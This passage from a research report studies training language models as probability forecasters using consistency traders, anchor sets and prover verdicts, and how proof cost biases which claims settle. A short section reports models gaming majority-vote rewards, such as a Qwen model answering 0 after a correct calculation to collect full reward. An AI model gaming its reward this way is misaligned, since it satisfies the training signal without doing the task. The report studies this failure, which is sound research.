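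General ability probably explains part of this. The models' error rates on a college-level exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for V. A second measure of consistency, based on how large a conflict random noise could produce, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in newer models. They asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next daily return. The average guaranteed profit per share ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. They also asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns two, five and ten years away, and calculated the guaranteed profit without waiting for the outcomes. It was between 0.007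 and 0.008, about four times the next-day figure.

None of this shows that making a forecaster more consistent makes it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does by adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. For each question, a program generated logically related questions, asked the model about all of them, and moved the answers to the consistent prices that a trader would choose against the market maker. It then returned the new price for the original question, and could repeat the process on its own output. The table gives results on the news questions after four rounds. "Related event" means the rule that the probability of A must equal the weighted average of its probabilities with and without another event B.

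| Patched relation | V on that relation | Average V on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003, 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Related event | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Patching always reduced the conflicts it targeted, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. For example, patching negation raised V on the conditional check from 0.062 to 0.131. The last row is more encouraging, though its gains may come simply from averaging more forecasts.

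Patching negation made the Brier score worse, even though moving conflicting prices to the nearest consistent ones lowers their total Brier score in every outcome. This was possible because the benchmark scored only the original question. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.6, and the event happens. Patching moves the prices to 0.6 and 0.4, which improves the score for the negation from 0.36 to 0.16 but worsens the score for the original from 0.04 to 0.16. If a model handles plain questions better than negated ones, patching will mix good forecasts with bad ones.

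For a claim and its negation, the total improvement is exactly 2g², whatever the outcome. With prices of 0.8 and 0.6, this is 0.08, but if g is only 0.01, it is 0.0002. If a predictor's prices are already nearly consistent, the guaranteed gain in accuracy from removing the remaining conflicts is therefore tiny. Training could achieve a larger gain if learning to avoid conflicts also improved the predictor's reasoning, which patching cannot do.

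### Training against an exact trader

Dragonevskiy tested whether training works better than patching. The experiments limit the trader to bets on at most k claims that together form an instance of a logical rule. With k = 2, the trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats, such as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. With k = 3, the trader can also bet on the three claims "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C".

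Finding the best bets takes polynomial time for any fixed k, while checking the consistency of a whole set of claims is NP-hard. But the limit makes the trader miss some conflicts. Suppose the temperature must fall in one of three bands, and the predictor quotes 0.5 for each. No two of these prices conflict, but a trader that sells a third of a share in each band receives 0.50 and pays out 0.33.

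Before any training, Dragonevskiy measured four models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one called SmolLM3. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to stop the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for all of them. The highest median was only 0.024, but a closer look showed large conflicts of particular kinds. Betting on the same claim in two formats earned an average of 0.15 per share against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.064 against the 7-billion-parameter one. The training experiments therefore used a k = 2 trader that bet on negations and on pairs of formats.

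For two claims, a formula gives the trader's best bets, so the first training experiments needed no trader network. The first experiment trained the 1.5B model for 1,000 steps with four random seeds and no anchor set. A control group learned only to answer factual questions, and the other group also received the penalty λg, with λ = 1.

The median profit on negations fell from 0.237 before training to 0.003. But average accuracy on new factual questions was 79%, compared with 86% in the control group. Average accuracy was 70%, compared with 95% in the control group, on questions such as whether A is taller than C, given that A is taller than B and B is taller than C.

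The four runs behind these averages differed widely. One was as accurate as the control group and had few conflicts. In two, accuracy on the reasoning questions fell to the level of guessing. Further tests showed two kinds of collapse. Sometimes the model quoted about 0.5 for everything, and sometimes it quoted extreme prices that were consistent with one another but bore little relation to the truth.

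The second experiment added an anchor set and its Brier term. Dragonevskiy left claims about invented people and places out of this set because a predictor should price them at about 0.5. The main group had ten runs with λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5. The table compares the versions of the 1.5B model, including some from later experiments.

| Training | Runs | Median profit on negations | Average profit on two formats | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on reasoning |
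|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and trader | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts and anchor set | 10 | 0.118 | 0.137 | | |
| Facts, trader and anchor set | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |
| Facts, learned trader and anchor set | 4 | 0.000 | 0.041 | 84% | 74% |

With the exact trader and the anchor set, the model had few conflicts and was about as accurate as the control group. The differences were within the variation between runs. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard. One of the other two clearly lost accuracy, and the other narrowly missed the required 85% on the reasoning questions.

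The anchor set may not be the only reason the second experiment avoided collapse, because two other things also changed. The main group had a lower λ, which weakens the pressure from the trader. Four further runs with λ = 1 and an anchor set also stayed accurate, so the lower λ is probably not the explanation. But Dragonevskiy also started saving a version of the model every 200 steps and keeping the one with the best combined score for accuracy and consistency. This rule alone might discard many collapsed versions. A group with the rule and the trader but no anchor set would have separated the effect of the rule from that of the anchor set.

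Consistency can spread to some rules on which the trader did not bet, at least when the claims use the same words. Dragonevskiy predicted that training at k = 2 would not reduce conflicts among three claims. In the first experiment, the change for claims about "A and B" was within the noise, as predicted. But in the second, the profit on comparisons such as "A is higher than C" fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020.

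### What the trader adds

The "facts and anchor set" row comes from an ablation, which removed the trader to see what it contributed. The anchor set alone cut the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, a factor of about 2.4, and adding the trader cut it by a further factor of about 80. This makes sense, because a predictor that learns the right prices for a claim and its negation also learns prices that add up to 1.

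For pairs of formats, the anchor set did not help. The profit was 0.137 with it and 0.116 without it, while adding the trader reduced the profit to 0.041. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) also reports that common ways of improving calibration left logical conflicts unchanged. In 31% of its comparisons, models were less confident on the logically easier question. But Andrews cites a result by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model only for accurate forecasts and found that its conflicts on the ten checks also decreased. Scoring settled claims may therefore remove some conflicts, but not reliably.

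Dragonevskiy also compared training with a form of patching that moves the untrained model's prices to the nearest consistent ones. Patching raised accuracy on negation pairs from 53% to 61% but lowered it on pairs of formats from 50% to 47%. Paleka and colleagues also found that forcing two answers to agree helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### A trader that has to learn

A formula can find the best bets only if someone has already listed the related claims. In a third experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the formula with a small neural network that divided a budget among eight pairs of claims. Four pairs were real, and the other four were decoys on which no bet can guarantee a profit, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. The network received the prices and surface features, such as how many words the two claims shared, but not which pairs were real.

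At first this trader put about half its budget on the real pairs, as random choice would, but by the end it put 75% on them. This was enough to make the predictor as consistent as the exact trader had made it. However, accuracy on the reasoning questions was only 74% and varied a lot between runs.

This shows that a trader can learn to recognise profitable pairs, but the task was much easier than searching a real collection of claims. A thousand claims form 499,500 pairs, and few of them may be usefully related. If the trader misses most of the related pairs, its low profit will make the predictor look more consistent than it is. The surface features could also mislead the trader when two conjectures are logically related but share no words.

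In 2024, Paleka and colleagues proposed a similar adversary that generates checks it predicts a forecaster will fail. Andrews suggests having a second model write new problems based on the first model's earlier failures. Either could be a trader that proposes claims as well as betting on them, but a program would then have to verify how the claims are related. Otherwise, the trader might earn money from a claim wrongly labeled as the negation of another.

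### Larger models and other wordings

The results at 7 billion parameters are mixed. Training reduced the median profit on negations from 0.118 to 0.000, but the average profit on two formats only halved, from 0.059 to 0.030, and just missed the target set in advance. One of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Dragonevskiy then tried either halving λ to 0.15 or raising μ to 0.8, with two runs each, and all four runs stayed accurate. The right weights may depend on model size, but four runs are too few to establish how.

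The 7B model also shows why a low guaranteed profit is hard to interpret. Dragonevskiy scored each price for confidence, with 0 for a price of 0.5 and 1 for a price of 0 or 1. Before any training, the 7B model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of claim. Its prices rarely conflicted, but mainly because it was nearly certain about everything, even when it had no basis for an answer. SmolLM3 was much more confident about real places than invented ones, as a well-informed predictor should be.

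Extreme confidence did not always produce consistency. On claims about mountain heights and river lengths, the median profit against the 7B model was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.50. A model loses that much only if it is nearly certain that a claim is true in one wording and nearly certain that it is false in another. This failure was not visible in the average over all claims.

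The main result also appeared in a second model family. In six runs of Microsoft's Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, average profit on negations fell from 0.221 in the control group to 0.076, and average profit on two formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061. Accuracy on facts was 82%, compared with 78% in the control group.

Dragonevskiy also tested whether Phi-3.5 had merely learned to react to a particular phrase. Training had always used the Russian for "it is not the case that", and the test used the Russian for "it is false that". The median profit was 0.005 with the new phrase, compared with 0.126 in the control group. That was still far higher than the almost exactly zero profit with the familiar phrase, so part of what the model learned was specific to the wording.

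All of these experiments come from one author and use small models and claims generated from templates. The test claims were new but came from the same families of templates, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over to ordinary text. None of the claims was an open conjecture, because the real ones had known answers and the invented ones had no answer.

### Why consistency alone does not prevent collapse

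The guaranteed profit is zero for every consistent set of prices, including inaccurate ones. Once the predictor's prices are consistent, the betting term has no further effect, even if the prices are useless.

Quoting 0.5 for everything is the simplest example. It satisfies the rules for negations, paraphrases and implications, and even the limits on the price of "A and B". More varied claims can rule it out, as the three temperature bands do. But they can't rule out the second kind of collapse, in which a predictor chooses any plausible world and quotes 1 for everything true in it and 0 for everything false. These prices pass every possible logical check because they describe a logically possible world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. Such forecasts are consistent, and a trader can profit from them only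 when the outcomes arrive.

A predictor can remove a conflict between its prices without losing information. The betting term moves the prices of a claim and its negation by the same amount in the same direction. If each price could be adjusted independently, prices of 0.8 and 0.6 would become 0.6 and 0.4, which still favor the claim. However, each weight in a neural network affects many prices. Pulling every price halfway to 0.5 loses information, but it halves every negation conflict in the batch at once and may be much easier to learn than thousands of separate corrections.

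*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes a similar effect in majority voting, another way of training without known answers. The model answers a question several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. A weight that shifts all the model's answers in the same way gets reward from every question, while a weight that affects one question gets reward only from that one. The paper cites He and colleagues (2026), who found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but that models consistently learned to game the reward with 512 or more.

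*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme case. After 846 steps of training on majority votes, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a physics problem. It received the full reward both times because all its attempts at each problem gave the same answer.

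*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority voting drives the model's initially most probable answer towards probability 1, even when that answer is wrong. Betting doesn't push prices towards certainty in this way, because a trader can no more make a guaranteed profit from prices of 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation than from prices of 1 and 0. Neither method can distinguish a true set of answers from a false one that is equally consistent.

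For this reason, Andrews recommends using consistency only alongside other training signals. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for training models to be consistent across related questions and give the same warning, because a model might avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers to everything. They would combine the consistency term with ordinary training on known answers or limit how far the model can move from its starting point.

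### How large and varied the anchor set must be

A claim is open when some plausible worlds make it true and others make it false, so any price from 0 to 1 is consistent with correct prices on all the settled claims. Even a perfect anchor set therefore cannot determine an open claim's price by logic alone. Training on the anchor set can improve that price only if the network generalizes from settled claims to open ones.

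The variety of the anchor set may therefore matter more than its size. Suppose the set contains only facts about capitals and rivers, and the open claims are conjectures about integer sequences. A predictor could price the facts accurately and quote 0.5 for every conjecture and its negation. Each pair of prices would sum to 1, so a trader betting on negations would find nothing to exploit. To make this harder, the trainer should draw anchor claims from the same sources as the open ones, in the same style and with a similar range of difficulty. The trainer can then test the match by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds easily, the predictor could also treat them differently.

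A rough calculation gives a sense of the size required. Suppose the predictor quotes 0.7 for claims that are true only 60% of the time. To detect the error at about two standard errors, the trainer needs

4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² = 84

independent settled claims at that price. With ten kinds of claim and five price levels, this comes to 4,200. The predictor can probably manage with fewer if lessons from one kind of claim apply to others, but it will need more if many claims depend on the same underlying fact. The figure is similar to the thousands of questions that most of the forecasting studies used.

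Dragonevskiy did not vary the size of the anchor set, and the set's coverage was unusually good. It included the real-world claims the trader bet on and their negations, and the accuracy tests used new facts of the same kinds. The experiments therefore show what consistency training can do when the trainer knows most of the answers, but not how well it works when only 5% of the claims have settled, or when the settled claims come from one branch of mathematics and the open ones from another.

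An experimenter could study training with few settled claims, without waiting for conjectures to settle, by taking claims with known answers and hiding most of the answers from the trainer. Comparing runs with and without a trader as more answers are hidden would show whether consistency makes each settled claim more useful. Logical relations might spread information from the settled claims to the others, or the betting term might dominate as the number of settled claims shrinks and cause more collapses.

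Another untested idea is to let the predictor quote a buying price and a higher selling price for each claim. A narrow gap around 0.5 would mean the evidence is evenly balanced, while a wide gap would mean the predictor has little basis for a price. A trader can make a guaranteed profit only if no consistent set of prices fits inside all the gaps. However, this allows a new kind of collapse, since a predictor that buys at 0 and sells at 1 never loses anything. Dragonevskiy suggests rewarding narrow gaps while other traders use settled claims to punish gaps that are narrower than the evidence supports, and conjectures that the two incentives together would produce gaps whose width matches the evidence. This would also need an anchor set, because traders cannot tell from logical conflicts alone that a narrow gap is around the wrong price.

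## How proof cost decides which claims the predictor learns from

The trainer can enlarge the anchor set during training by adding claims as the prover settles them. But with a limited proof budget, the prover settles some kinds of claim more often than others, and it may settle true claims more often than false ones. A predictor that learns only from settled claims may quote bad prices for open ones, even if every verdict is correct.

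### Four percentages from one batch

Suppose the trainer has 1,000 claims, 500 of them true. With the same budget for each claim, the prover settles 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Open | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

These counts give four percentages, each of which answers a different question.

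| Percentage | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 300 of 400 | If the prover settles a claim, how likely is the claim to be true? |
| 30% | 300 of 1,000 | How likely is the prover to prove a claim within the budget? |
| 50% | 500 of 1,000 | Before any search, how likely is a claim to be true? |
| 33% | 200 of 600 | After the search has failed, how likely is a claim to be true? |

If the predictor can't tell the claims apart, it learns to quote 0.75 when trained only on the settled ones, and 0.30 when open claims are counted as false. A share in the truth of a claim is worth 0.50 before the proof search and 0.33 afterwards if the claim is still open.

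The trainer may not notice the error, because a constant price of 0.75 has a Brier score of 0.19 on the settled claims, which looks good. On the open claims, the same price scores 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.5 would score.

Betting can make a correct price worse. Suppose the predictor prices every claim at 0.50, and the trainer refunds bets on open claims. A trader that buys one share of each claim gains 0.50 on each of 300 claims and loses 0.50 on each of 100, for a profit of 100. The betting term then pushes the price up to 0.75, where the trader breaks even.

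Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices are right on average over a suitable sequence of claims. Their theorem assumes that every claim in the sequence has a verdict, and that a program can compute the verdict on each claim that counts towards the average by roughly the time the market prices the next such claim. A prover that gives up on 600 of 1,000 claims leaves those 600 without a verdict, so the first assumption fails.

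### Which claims settle first

One example settles an existence claim as true, but settling it as false means ruling out every possible example, which can take vastly more computation. In the earlier problem of splitting the numbers from 1 to n into two sets so that neither contains a solution to a² + b² = c², a suitable split for n = 7,824 fits in less than a kilobyte. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used 800 processor cores for about two days to show that no such split exists for n = 7,825. Their proof was 200 terabytes, and its compressed certificate was 68 gigabytes.

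To find BB(5), the project described in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) had to decide whether each of 181,385,789 Turing machines halts. In the paper's simplified account, the first program settled 175,373,810 of them, and 27.6% of those halted. Of the remaining 6,011,979 machines, only 183 halted, or about one in 33,000. A predictor that had learned the halting frequency from the first group would have given each remaining machine a 0.28 probability of halting.

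The Equational Theories Project had a similar pattern. More than fifty people determined which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025, *The Equational Theories Project*), settling about 22 million claims, of which 37% were true. *Equational Theories Project* (Weber and Tsyrklevich, 2025) reports that the participants had formal proofs of all the true implications by day 9 but didn't find the last refutations until day 57. Every claim still open after day 9 was therefore false, although nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

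True implications were easier here because each has a finite proof by substitution, which a program can find quickly. A refutation needs an algebraic structure that obeys one law and breaks the other, and sometimes that structure must be infinite. The hardest refutation took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

Bolan and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the project's results as of 16 October 2024, when 362 claims were still open. It was right on 99.7% of the claims held out for testing. But those open claims made up less than 0.002% of the total, so the network could have been wrong about all of them without visibly changing a score like this.

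For claims of the form "for every x", the bias goes the other way, because a single counterexample refutes a false one. A Claude model refuted Sun's conjecture about sums of prime counts this way. If a batch contains both forms, the two biases can cancel in the average. Suppose half of the 1,000 claims are existence claims with the settlement rates above, and half are universal claims with the rates swapped. The prover then proves 200 claims and refutes 200, so half of the settled claims are true, as in the whole batch. But a predictor that distinguishes the two forms by their wording will learn to quote 0.75 for existence claims and 0.25 for universal ones, when both should be 0.50.

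Provers are also stronger in some fields than in others. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a prover succeeded on 341 of 660 theorems about seL4, the core of an operating system, and that its success rate varied by type of theorem. On three security projects, its success rate ranged from 43% to 60%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, *h1* proved 90 of 100 advanced algebra problems, but 14 of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams. It settled 8 of 236 conjectures listed as open.

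Even among open problems, those settled first may not be typical. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős problems that AI solved in January 2026 as relatively easy. One of them had already appeared, with a different purpose, in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Badly translated claims can be especially easy to settle. *h1* found several by producing short disproofs, including one of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. Suppose 10 of the 500 true claims have faulty formal statements, and the prover refutes all 10. If it also refutes 100 claims that are really false, then 9% of its "false" labels (10 of 110) are wrong, although only 2% of the true claims were badly translated.

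### Proof length and search cost

*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) tested language models on two software-verification projects. Most models had high success rates on theorems with short proofs and lower rates on those with more steps, though they proved some theorems with long proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that success correlated strongly with proof length. For the vast majority of solved problems, the shortest proof had fewer than 30 lines, while one failed attempt ran to 2,045.

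With more effort, provers can find longer proofs. In *APOLLO* (2025), a program repaired models' failed proofs by breaking them into smaller parts. The repaired proofs were on average at least twice as long as those the models wrote without help. The longest proof from *h1* had 7,124 lines, and its longest successful attempt took 95 hours.

Proof length is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it depends on who writes the proof. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) found that, on 688 tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the median human proof added 9 lines and the median model proof added 24. A trainer should therefore only compare the lengths of proofs written by the same prover.

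The trainer also can't know the length of a proof that nobody has found, but the amount of surrounding code is visible in advance. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) found that in most of seven Lean projects, the prover was more likely to fail on theorems with more preceding code. In one project, most theorems with over 40,000 characters of preceding code stayed unproved.

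Search time depends on the prover's settings as well as the claim. Bolan and colleagues describe a proof that one program took several hours to find. With better settings, the same program found a proof in 0.2 seconds.

Increasing a prover's budget usually has diminishing returns. The table compares three provers at two budgets each. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) used miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and *h1* used 100 research conjectures with known solutions. The last column gives the share of problems each prover failed to solve at the smaller budget but solved at the larger one, out of all those it failed to solve at the smaller budget.

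| Prover | Increase in budget | Solved | Share of leftover problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pythagoras-Prover*, 4B model | 64 times | 86.1% → 89.8% | 27% |
| *h1* with DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 16 times | 50% → 64% | 28% |
| *h1* with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 times | 66% → 73% | 21% |

If the problems had been equally hard, the sixfold increase in the last row would have solved more than 99% of the leftover problems. The problems that stay open are harder than those that settle.

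Some test sets exclude hard problems. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) used 458 theorems whose known proofs have two to five steps. A predictor trained on an anchor set drawn from such a collection would learn nothing from it about claims that need long proofs.

Failed searches would also take 88% of the money spent on the 1,000 claims if costs matched those in Adamczewski's experiment, which were about $10 per settled claim and up to $50 per open one.

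### Reweighting the settled claims

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples in which some cases are more likely to appear than others. If a claim has a chance π of settling, it counts as 1/π claims when it does settle. In the example, each proved claim counts as 1/0.6 claims and each refuted claim as 1/0.2. The 300 proofs then represent 500 true claims and the 100 refutations represent 500 false ones, which gives the correct share of true claims, 50%.

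However, the trainer can't calculate these weights from the prover's record, which contains only 300 proofs, 100 refutations and 600 open claims. If all the open claims are false, 30% of the batch is true, and the prover settles every true claim and 14% of the false ones. If they are all true, 90% of the batch is true, and the prover settles 33% of the true claims and every false one. Any share of true claims between 30% and 90% fits the record equally well, and a larger batch of the same kind would not narrow this range. Weighting every settled claim by the overall settlement rate of 40% doesn't help either, because the weights are then equal and the estimate stays at 75%.

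Reweighting works under two assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out. The first is that labels are "missing at random", meaning that among claims with the same recorded features, whether a claim settles doesn't depend on whether it's true. The second, called overlap, is that every claim has some chance of settling.

Suppose the batch covers two fields, and the field explains the whole difference in settlement rates.

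| Field | Claims | True | Chance of settling | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 440 | 380 | 75% | 285 | 45 |
| Graph theory | 560 | 120 | 12.5% | 15 | 55 |

The totals are the same as before, but now the trainer can calculate each field's settlement rate without knowing which open claims are true. Each settled algebra claim counts as 1/0.75 claims and each settled graph theory claim counts as 8, so the estimated number of true claims is 380 in algebra plus 120 in graph theory, or 500.

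In this case, the weights are unnecessary if the predictor can identify a claim's field. It learns to quote 0.86 for algebra and 0.21 for graph theory, which are also the right prices for open claims. Weights based on visible features correct the overall average and can help a predictor too simple to use those features properly, but they can't correct for a cause of settlement that the trainer hasn't recorded.

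*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) tested this in a simulation of medical diagnosis, where the model learned only from patients who had been tested. Weights based on the model's own inputs made no difference. When the weights also used a hidden cause of testing, which was known because it was built into the simulation, the model ranked a random patient with the condition above one without it 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

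Proof search probably has hidden causes of this kind. A language model might search only briefly for a proof of a claim it rates as likely false, for reasons that aren't recorded. Overlap can also fail, since no amount of search will settle a claim that is independent of the axioms. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that without overlap, learning typically requires strong assumptions about how patterns in the labelled cases extend to the unlabelled ones.

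Even correct weights can make the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted claims can dominate it. A common measure of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each claim. By this measure, the 400 settled claims in the original example are equivalent to about 300 equally weighted ones. If the prover refuted only 2% of the false claims, the 10 refutations would count as 50 each, and the settled set would be equivalent to only 39 equally weighted claims.

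One can also combine the weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does for related problems. These "doubly robust" estimates are accurate if either the weights or the outcome model is right, but they still assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features.

### Auditing open claims

The trainer can learn about the open claims directly by choosing some at random and searching again with a larger budget. Suppose the trainer audits 60 of the 600, and all 60 settle. About 20 will be true and 40 false. Each audited claim stands for ten open ones, so the estimate is 300 + 200 = 500 true claims out of 1,000. This estimate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

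The same weights fix the betting problem. The trainer multiplies the profit or loss on each audited claim by ten and refunds bets on the other open claims. The trader that bought one share of everything at 0.50 made 100 on the claims that settled initially. It now also gains 10 × 20 × 0.50 = 100 on the true audited claims and loses 10 × 40 × 0.50 = 200 on the false ones. Its total profit is 0, so it no longer makes money when the price is correct.

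An audit is much less informative if many of the audited claims stay open. Suppose the larger budget settles 12 of the 20 true claims and 8 of the 40 false ones. If we treated these 20 verdicts as a fair sample, they would suggest that 60% of the open claims are true, almost twice the real figure. Without that assumption, and ignoring sampling error, the audit only narrows the possible share of true claims in the whole batch from 30–90% to 42–82%.

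For hard conjectures, this is likely to be the usual result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems a budget of 300 dollars for each of 68 open problems chosen for their interest and difficulty. It reports a success rate of 3%, at a cost of roughly 10,000 dollars per solution. An audit of 60 such problems would cost up to 18,000 dollars and settle about two. AlphaProof's most intensive method is even more expensive. It uses 500 days of computation on one of Google's specialised chips for each problem, according to *NanoProof* (2026). Sixty problems would take 30,000 chip-days, compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement-learning stage of AlphaProof's training.

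Studying selection may take less compute on a collection where every answer is already known. For example, the trainer could run a prover with a short time limit on the claims from the Equational Theories Project and compare how often it settles the true claims and the false ones. The resulting weights would apply to other conjectures only if selection works similarly there, which the trainer could check on a second collection with known answers.

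### Predicting the prover's verdict

The predictor can also forecast what the prover will do with a given budget B. There are three possible results (a proof, a refutation or neither), and one of them always happens, so no claim has a missing label. In the example, the right probabilities are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. The probability that the claim is true is then

q = P(proved within B) + P(open after B) × r

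where r is the probability that a claim is true if it stays open. With r = 1/3, this gives 0.30 + 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.50. The prover's record provides everything in the formula except r, so audits can concentrate on estimating that one number.

Traders can help keep the two kinds of price consistent. If the prover's verdicts are sound, "proved within B" should never cost more than truth, as with a dated contract, and the prices of truth and "refuted within B" should sum to at most 1. If the predictor quotes 0.25 for truth and 0.30 for "proved within B", a trader can buy a share in truth and sell one in "proved within B" for a guaranteed profit of 0.05.

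The drawback is that forecasts of verdicts go out of date when the prover improves. Each forecast needs to be tied to a specific prover and budget, or the predictor will mix up old and new results.

### Modelling the time to settlement

A fixed budget discards useful information about how quickly claims settled. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can use this information. It treats an open claim as a censored observation, meaning the trainer knows only that settling it would take more than the budget B.

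Suppose each further search with the same budget settles 60% of the true claims still open and 20% of the false ones. Each search then leaves 40% of those true claims and 80% of those false ones open, so the odds that an open claim is true halve. The right price for a claim that stays open falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one search, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three.

Alternatively, the prover may be unable to settle any of the 600 open claims, in which case the right price stays at 1/3 however large the trainer's budget. The earlier table suggests that real collections are in between, with a mixture of easy claims, hard claims and claims that will never settle. A cure model, named after patients who recover and are no longer at risk, allows for claims that never settle. But data collected up to a budget B can't distinguish these from claims that would settle only far beyond B, so their estimated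 number depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

If every search ends at the same budget, stopping shows only that the claim is still open, but if the prover gives up early on claims that look hopeless, stopping is evidence about the claim. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) discusses corrections for this kind of censoring in medicine. These corrections require a record of the factors that led to the censoring, and they don't reveal the outcomes of patients whose recovery nobody observed.

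Some variation in settlement is luck. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, two conjectures were solved in only one of three attempts. This luck does not bias the sample if it is equally likely to help settle true and false claims. Repeating searches on the same claims can show how much of the variation is due to luck.

### Deciding where to spend the proof budget

If the trainer allocates searches at random, it knows each claim's chance of a search and doesn't have to estimate it. Suppose the trainer randomly gives half of the 1,000 claims the original budget and the other half a larger one, which settles 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones. The first half gives the earlier range of 30–90%. In the second half, the prover proves 200 of the 500 claims and refutes 125, so between 40% and 75% are true. Because the split was random, the narrower range applies to both halves, apart from sampling error.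 *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a related method for cases where the person who decides whether to collect a label is assigned at random.

Random selection of claims matters less for training provers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes the dynamic selection of problems by AlphaProof's central program. If such a program favours claims on which the prover is making progress, it may train the prover well but give the predictor a biased sample. One compromise is to use most of the budget on claims chosen by any rule that seems useful and reserve a fixed share, perhaps 10%, for claims chosen at random. The trainer should record each claim's chance of selection when the choice is made, since it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

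Traders could also pay for proof attempts. Suppose a trader buys 100 shares at 0.50 dollars each in a claim it considers 80% likely to be true. A search costs 20 dollars and has a 60% chance of finding a proof if there is one. If bets on open claims are refunded, the search adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 50 = 24 dollars to the trader's expected profit, which is 4 dollars more than it costs. Letting traders pay for searches could therefore direct computation towards claims whose prices are wrong.

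But the same trader has no reason to pay for a search that might refute its claim. If buyers have most of the money, the prover will spend most of its time looking for proofs. In the extreme case, it would prove 300 of the 1,000 claims and refute none, so every settled claim would be true. The trainer could require each paid search to split its budget equally between looking for a proof and looking for a refutation, and could publish every verdict. Traders would still choose which claims the prover works on, so the random share of the budget would still be necessary. No one seems to have tested such a market.

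A trader who chooses what the prover works on might also influence the prices of claims that stay open. Suppose a reasoner gives X a probability of 0.50 and treats it as independent of B, a theorem to which it gives a probability of 0.20. Since B is a theorem, "X or B" is true whether or not X is. If someone reveals only that "X or B" is true, the reasoner raises the probability of X to 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. If someone then reveals "not-X or C", which is also true regardless of X because C is another theorem with a probability of 0.20, the probability of X returns to 0.50.

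*All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that, for a broad class of reasoners, someone who controls the order of proofs can keep moving the probability of a claim up and down forever while revealing only truths. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a remedy by Sam Eisenstat. His reasoner treats the list of proved sentences as a series of random draws, skipping any that would contradict earlier ones, and updates on which sentence came next. Any undecided sentence could be drawn next, so its probability can never fall below its chance of being drawn. This limits manipulation and makes the probabilities converge. It does not make them accurate when the prover finds easy proofs first, because the reasoner's model of how sentences get proved is then wrong.

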